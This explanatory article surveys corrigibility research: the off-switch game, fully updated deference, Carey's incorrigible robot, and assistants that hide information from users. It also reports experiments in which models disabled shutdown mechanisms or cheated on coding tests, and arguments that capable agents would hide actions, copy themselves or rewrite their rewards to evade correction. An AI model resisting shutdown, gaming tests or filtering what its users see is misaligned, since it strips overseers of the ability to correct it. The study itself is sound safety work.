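The two argue that this also makes agents safer, because people can correct a bad reward step by step. In their example, if an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They describe the idea in a few paragraphs and report no experiment, so there is no measured gain to compare with Cursor's.

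One weakness of the formula is that its upper level maximizes feedback, so the agent as a whole benefits from anything that makes the user report satisfaction, including flattery and manipulation. Measurements such as heart rate don't prevent this, because feedback determines how much they count. If a user is happier when her app ignores a bad night's sleep, the reward network can learn to give sleep less weight.

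Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents like these could become superhuman but argues that the plan to align them would fail. He says developers already correct rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see it do something unwanted, change the reward or the environment, and train again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while. But an agent that is good enough at planning will plan around a coming correction as it would any other obstacle, for example by hiding what it is doing.

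Byrnes also points out that such an agent chooses plans using its own learned estimate of how good they are. The true reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and usually improves the estimate. But if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

Byrnes thinks current chatbots give people misleading intuitions about agents that learn mainly from their own rewards. A chatbot gets most of its behavior from imitating human text, so its kindness is some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people. An agent that learns mainly from rewards doesn't get its behavior this way. It could understand well what people want and use this knowledge only to predict them, unless its reward made their welfare matter to it. Byrnes guesses that a suitable reward function exists, since some people are both very capable and kind,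 but he says nobody knows how to write one.

One reader replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, which would give companies a commercial reason to do it. Cursor, for example, fixed its loopholes because they made the product worse. But another reader expected such fixes to work in every case that developers test and fail in more extreme ones.

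Cursor's and OpenAI's experiences give Silver and Sutton some support, because in both cases people noticed the problem and could undo it. Those corrections depended on Cursor monitoring how often its agent edited code and on OpenAI still having the previous model. Byrnes is worried about systems that try to stop their developers from finding out about a problem, and neither of these systems was doing that.

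## Does a system that learns preferences stay open to correction?

Byrnes expects a capable planner to treat a coming correction as another obstacle to plan around. Assistance games attracted safety researchers partly because they seem to remove the motive to resist correction. A system that is trying to do what a person wants, and knows it may have misunderstood her, has a reason to let her stop it. This argument works in simple models, but how far it extends depends on how reliable the system believes itself and the person to be.

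### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing her, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that she either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

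A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But in this game, the robot's reward is the human's reward. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot learns from her decision whether the action is good before any harm is done, which is another case of the value of information.

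The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning were as likely as she was to trip the switch, a shutdown would give the robot little information about the action, and the robot would gain little by leaving the switch alone.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the person errs with probability $e$, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, waiting yields

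$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

The robot should therefore wait if $e$ is below 0.4. Once it is 99 percent sure the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields $9.9 - 10e$, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 0.01.

In both cases, the robot should defer as long as the person makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone. This limit changes when the stakes are unequal. If a bad action would lose 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good should still defer to someone who is wrong up to 9 percent of the time.

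Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

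$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgment, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

The formula suggests that designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain, but in the simulations, robots that were less certain than the evidence warranted were also less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, also point out that the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty, as Freedman and Gleave had shown in 2022. If interrupting the person lowers the payoff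 by 1 in the 60/40 example, the robot should wait only while $e$ is below 0.3.

### Fully updated deference

A learning system is supposed to grow more confident, say from 60 to 99 percent. As it does, its reason to defer fades, even if the person is as reliable as ever. The article *updated deference* develops this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, raised the objection in response to Russell's group at Berkeley.

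An AI might consider three possible goals and believe its programmers know which is right. It starts to pursue one, then sees the programmers walking toward the shutdown button. This is evidence that it chose the wrong goal, so letting them shut it down looks better than carrying on. But it could also avoid being shut down, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than the programmers, it will expect this to go better than leaving them to pursue the goal.

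In the 60/40 example, deferring to a person who errs 10 percent of the time yields 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study her until it judged such actions with only 1 percent error, and then decide for itself, it would get 5.9. This plan would be better even if the studying lowered that by 0.5. The robot has this incentive from the start, when it is only 60 percent sure, as long as it can foresee how much it will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the goal.

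Developers could not prevent this by making the AI believe that watching people cannot reveal the right goal, because the AI would then learn nothing from seeing a person reach for the button and would have no reason to defer to her. The article suggests looking for an AI that expects its own reasoning about goals to go wrong no matter how much evidence it gathers, but does not offer a working design.

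### Confidence in the wrong goal

Deferring less over time would do little harm if the system's confidence were always justified. But a robot that is 99 percent sure and right only 60 percent of the time will act at once and earn 2 on average. It would have earned 5 by waiting for the person, who errs 10 percent of the time.

Even an attempt to stop the robot may not correct it, because the robot interprets the attempt using its model of the person. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that an action is good, and the person reaches for the off switch. If it assumes that she errs one time in a thousand, its confidence falls to 9 percent. If it assumes one time in twenty, its confidence falls only to 84 percent, and it still expects to do better by going ahead.

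*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a route worth $2 - 52\theta$ and one worth 1, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes it calculate $2 + 52\theta$ for the first route. That route then looks better whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human tells the robot about $\theta$ changes its choice. When $\theta$ is 1, that choice loses her 50. This happens 5 percent of the time, which is enough to make the robot harmful on average, whatever she does. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

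Carey then tries several repairs:

- Forcing the robot to obey the shutdown instruction makes it useful again, unless it can take a path where the instruction never reaches it.
- A large reward for shutting down makes a robot without the error shut down too.
- Paying the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

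*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that, across a class of problems in which an agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward, no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility (openness to correction).

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together ensure a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Real users won't reliably meet the first. Carey would rather have a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code than one that depends on an entire prior being right.

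### What the replies assume

One reply to the worry that a system defers less as it learns is that a system that has learned correctly needs less correction. If its confidence is accurate, it stops deferring only when it would make fewer mistakes than the person, so continuing to defer would make her worse off. This assumes that its confidence is also accurate in unfamiliar situations, where accuracy is hardest to check. *updated deference* accepts that a prior that reliably led to the right values would largely solve the problem, but denies that anyone knows how to write one. The reply also assumes that people care only about results, but someone may want the final say over her own medical treatment even if a machine would choose better.

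Another reply is that preferences keep changing, so the system never finishes learning. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a good action becomes a bad one, or the reverse. A robot that was 99 percent sure an action was good should, without new evidence, be 94 percent sure after one month and 64 percent sure after a year. After that year, it should defer to a person who errs up to 36 percent of the time. This works only if developers build in roughly the right rate of change. It also assumes that the robot cannot track her changing preferences by watching her, because it could then stay confident without waiting for her decision. A system that expects preferences to change may also have a reason to influence them.

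Developers could also give the robot a broad model of the person, with some probability on her being careful, careless or better informed than the robot, and on her having many different goals. A surprising shutdown could then change the robot's estimate of her as well as of the action. But the possibilities have to include something close to the truth, and the robot has to be able to do the calculations. Carey argues that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. A robot that starts with a broad model can also settle on a mistaken explanation if it happens to fit what the robot has seen so far.

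### What freezing the weights fixes

A language model usually has no explicitly written prior or model of the human. Its weights serve as both, determining how it interprets a request and how it responds to an objection. Once developers freeze the weights, the network interprets all later evidence using those fixed weights.

A user can still tell the network to stop, and it can change course within the conversation. But if its training often rewarded getting past error messages and refused permissions, it might treat the instruction to stop as another technical problem to work around. Repeating the instruction would not necessarily help, for the same reason that more information about $\theta$ did not help Carey's faulty robot.

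Developers can correct a wrong prior by retraining the network after release, but somebody has to notice the problem, and the system must not interfere with the repair. *updated deference* argues that an AI could resist changes to its rule for learning goals for the same reason that it would resist changes to a fixed goal. The argument is about agents that plan to achieve a goal. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that how often real systems have settled goals of this kind is contested and partly untested.

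### When the assistant knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether its deletion program was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

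| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to allow the program on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only with the new one. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person will sometimes act without asking her.

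Giving the person more information or the assistant less lets the assistant always defer, provided she ends up knowing everything it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that a change that falls short of this can make the best assistant defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make it defer less, although the messages never reduce their expected reward.

An assistant may also have a reason to give the human less information than it could, even if it shares her goals perfectly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three possible reasons.

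The assistant may have information it cannot communicate. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant has information about which ones work with her other programs. If it cannot send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

An AI assistant may have an incentive to learn what its user prefers. If she is choosing between two similar computers, her choice reveals nothing about a larger choice the assistant will later make for her. By making one computer look like a different type of machine, the assistant can learn which type she likes.

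Or the system may expect the person to make mistakes. In one example, she chooses between two command options. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, she gets an average reward of about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the manual because she chooses less carefully when it shows that the better option is worth only 1.

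In theory, communication removes the first two motives. If the assistant can tell her what it knows and she can tell it what she wants, there is always a best pair of strategies in which it hides nothing. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter in practice, because messages take time and people misunderstand them. In 30,000 simulated product choices, when the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products did nothing but harm. Hiding them became more worthwhile as the assistant had more information of its own.

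Assistance games can also encourage openness. In another example, the best assistant turns error logging back on before installing software, so that the person learns whether the installation worked. Lang and colleagues had shown that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding such errors. But filtering what a person sees, which can help her when the assistant understands her goals, can also hide the evidence she needs to correct it when it has misunderstood them.

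### The argument for explicit uncertainty and incomplete preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a learning stage to the off-switch game. The human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to estimate how much she values each option, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. An earlier version of the argument appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

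Benavoli and colleagues proved that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of her values never does best by deferring to her. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and which of three approximate methods they used made little difference. They conclude that developers should not estimate human values with ordinary neural networks that give only point predictions.

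That conclusion applies to a robot that estimates values and then calculates the best action. A neural network can also learn directly when to defer, without representing uncertainty explicitly, much as CollabLLM learned when to ask questions. It is unclear whether it would keep deferring in unfamiliar situations.

The argument about incomplete preferences starts from the fact that people cannot always rank two options. For example, someone may be unable to compare a better-paid job with one that leaves more time for her children. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick one job today and the other next week. The robot would interpret this inconsistency as a mistake, though she has only weighed pay and time with her children differently on each occasion. A robot that is certain of her values would then have a reason to bypass her.

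Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer "I can't compare these", and want the robot to learn several value functions instead of one. This restores the guarantee that deferring to a rational person is never a clearly worse choice, even if her values conflict. Standard preference data for language models usually lacks this answer because annotators have to pick a winner. But under the same theory, an uncertain robot may still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes, even without incomplete preferences.

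To get a robot to obey shutdown instructions, the paper ranks obedience first and compares the value of tasks only between options that are equally obedient, rather than relying on uncertainty. A fixed bonus for obeying would not work, because enough unfinished tasks would eventually outweigh any finite bonus. The term "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to this ranking. The paper leaves for future work how to build such a ranking into a real system and how to handle a human and a robot with different beliefs about the world.

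### Are trained networks more deferential when they are uncertain?

No published experiment seems to directly test whether uncertainty about goals makes a trained network more likely to accept correction. The simulations by Benavoli and colleagues come closest, but their robot calculates its decision from a formula and has no trained policy.

Researchers have tested how language models respond to shutdown, but without varying how uncertain the models are about their goals. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which a model works through a series of tasks and is warned that it will be shut down before it finishes. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to complete the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take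 priority, than when it was in the user's message. This pattern is hard to explain as a calculation about who is more likely to be right, and could reflect habits from training on tasks where only completion earned a reward.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier questionnaires by Perez and others in which models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. It describes an attempt to shift a small model toward accepting shutdown by altering its internal activity. It also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in an invented scenario doesn't show that it has a goal of self-preservation.

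*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead rewrites the goal so that the agent pursues it as before but gains nothing by resisting updates. In one experiment, language models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and faced shutdown if they cheated. They cheated about 90 percent of the time. When the prompt gave them the rewritten goal, they stopped trying to avoid the shutdown that followed. So a prompt can make a model more accepting of shutdown without making it less sure of its goal, at least in a simple test.
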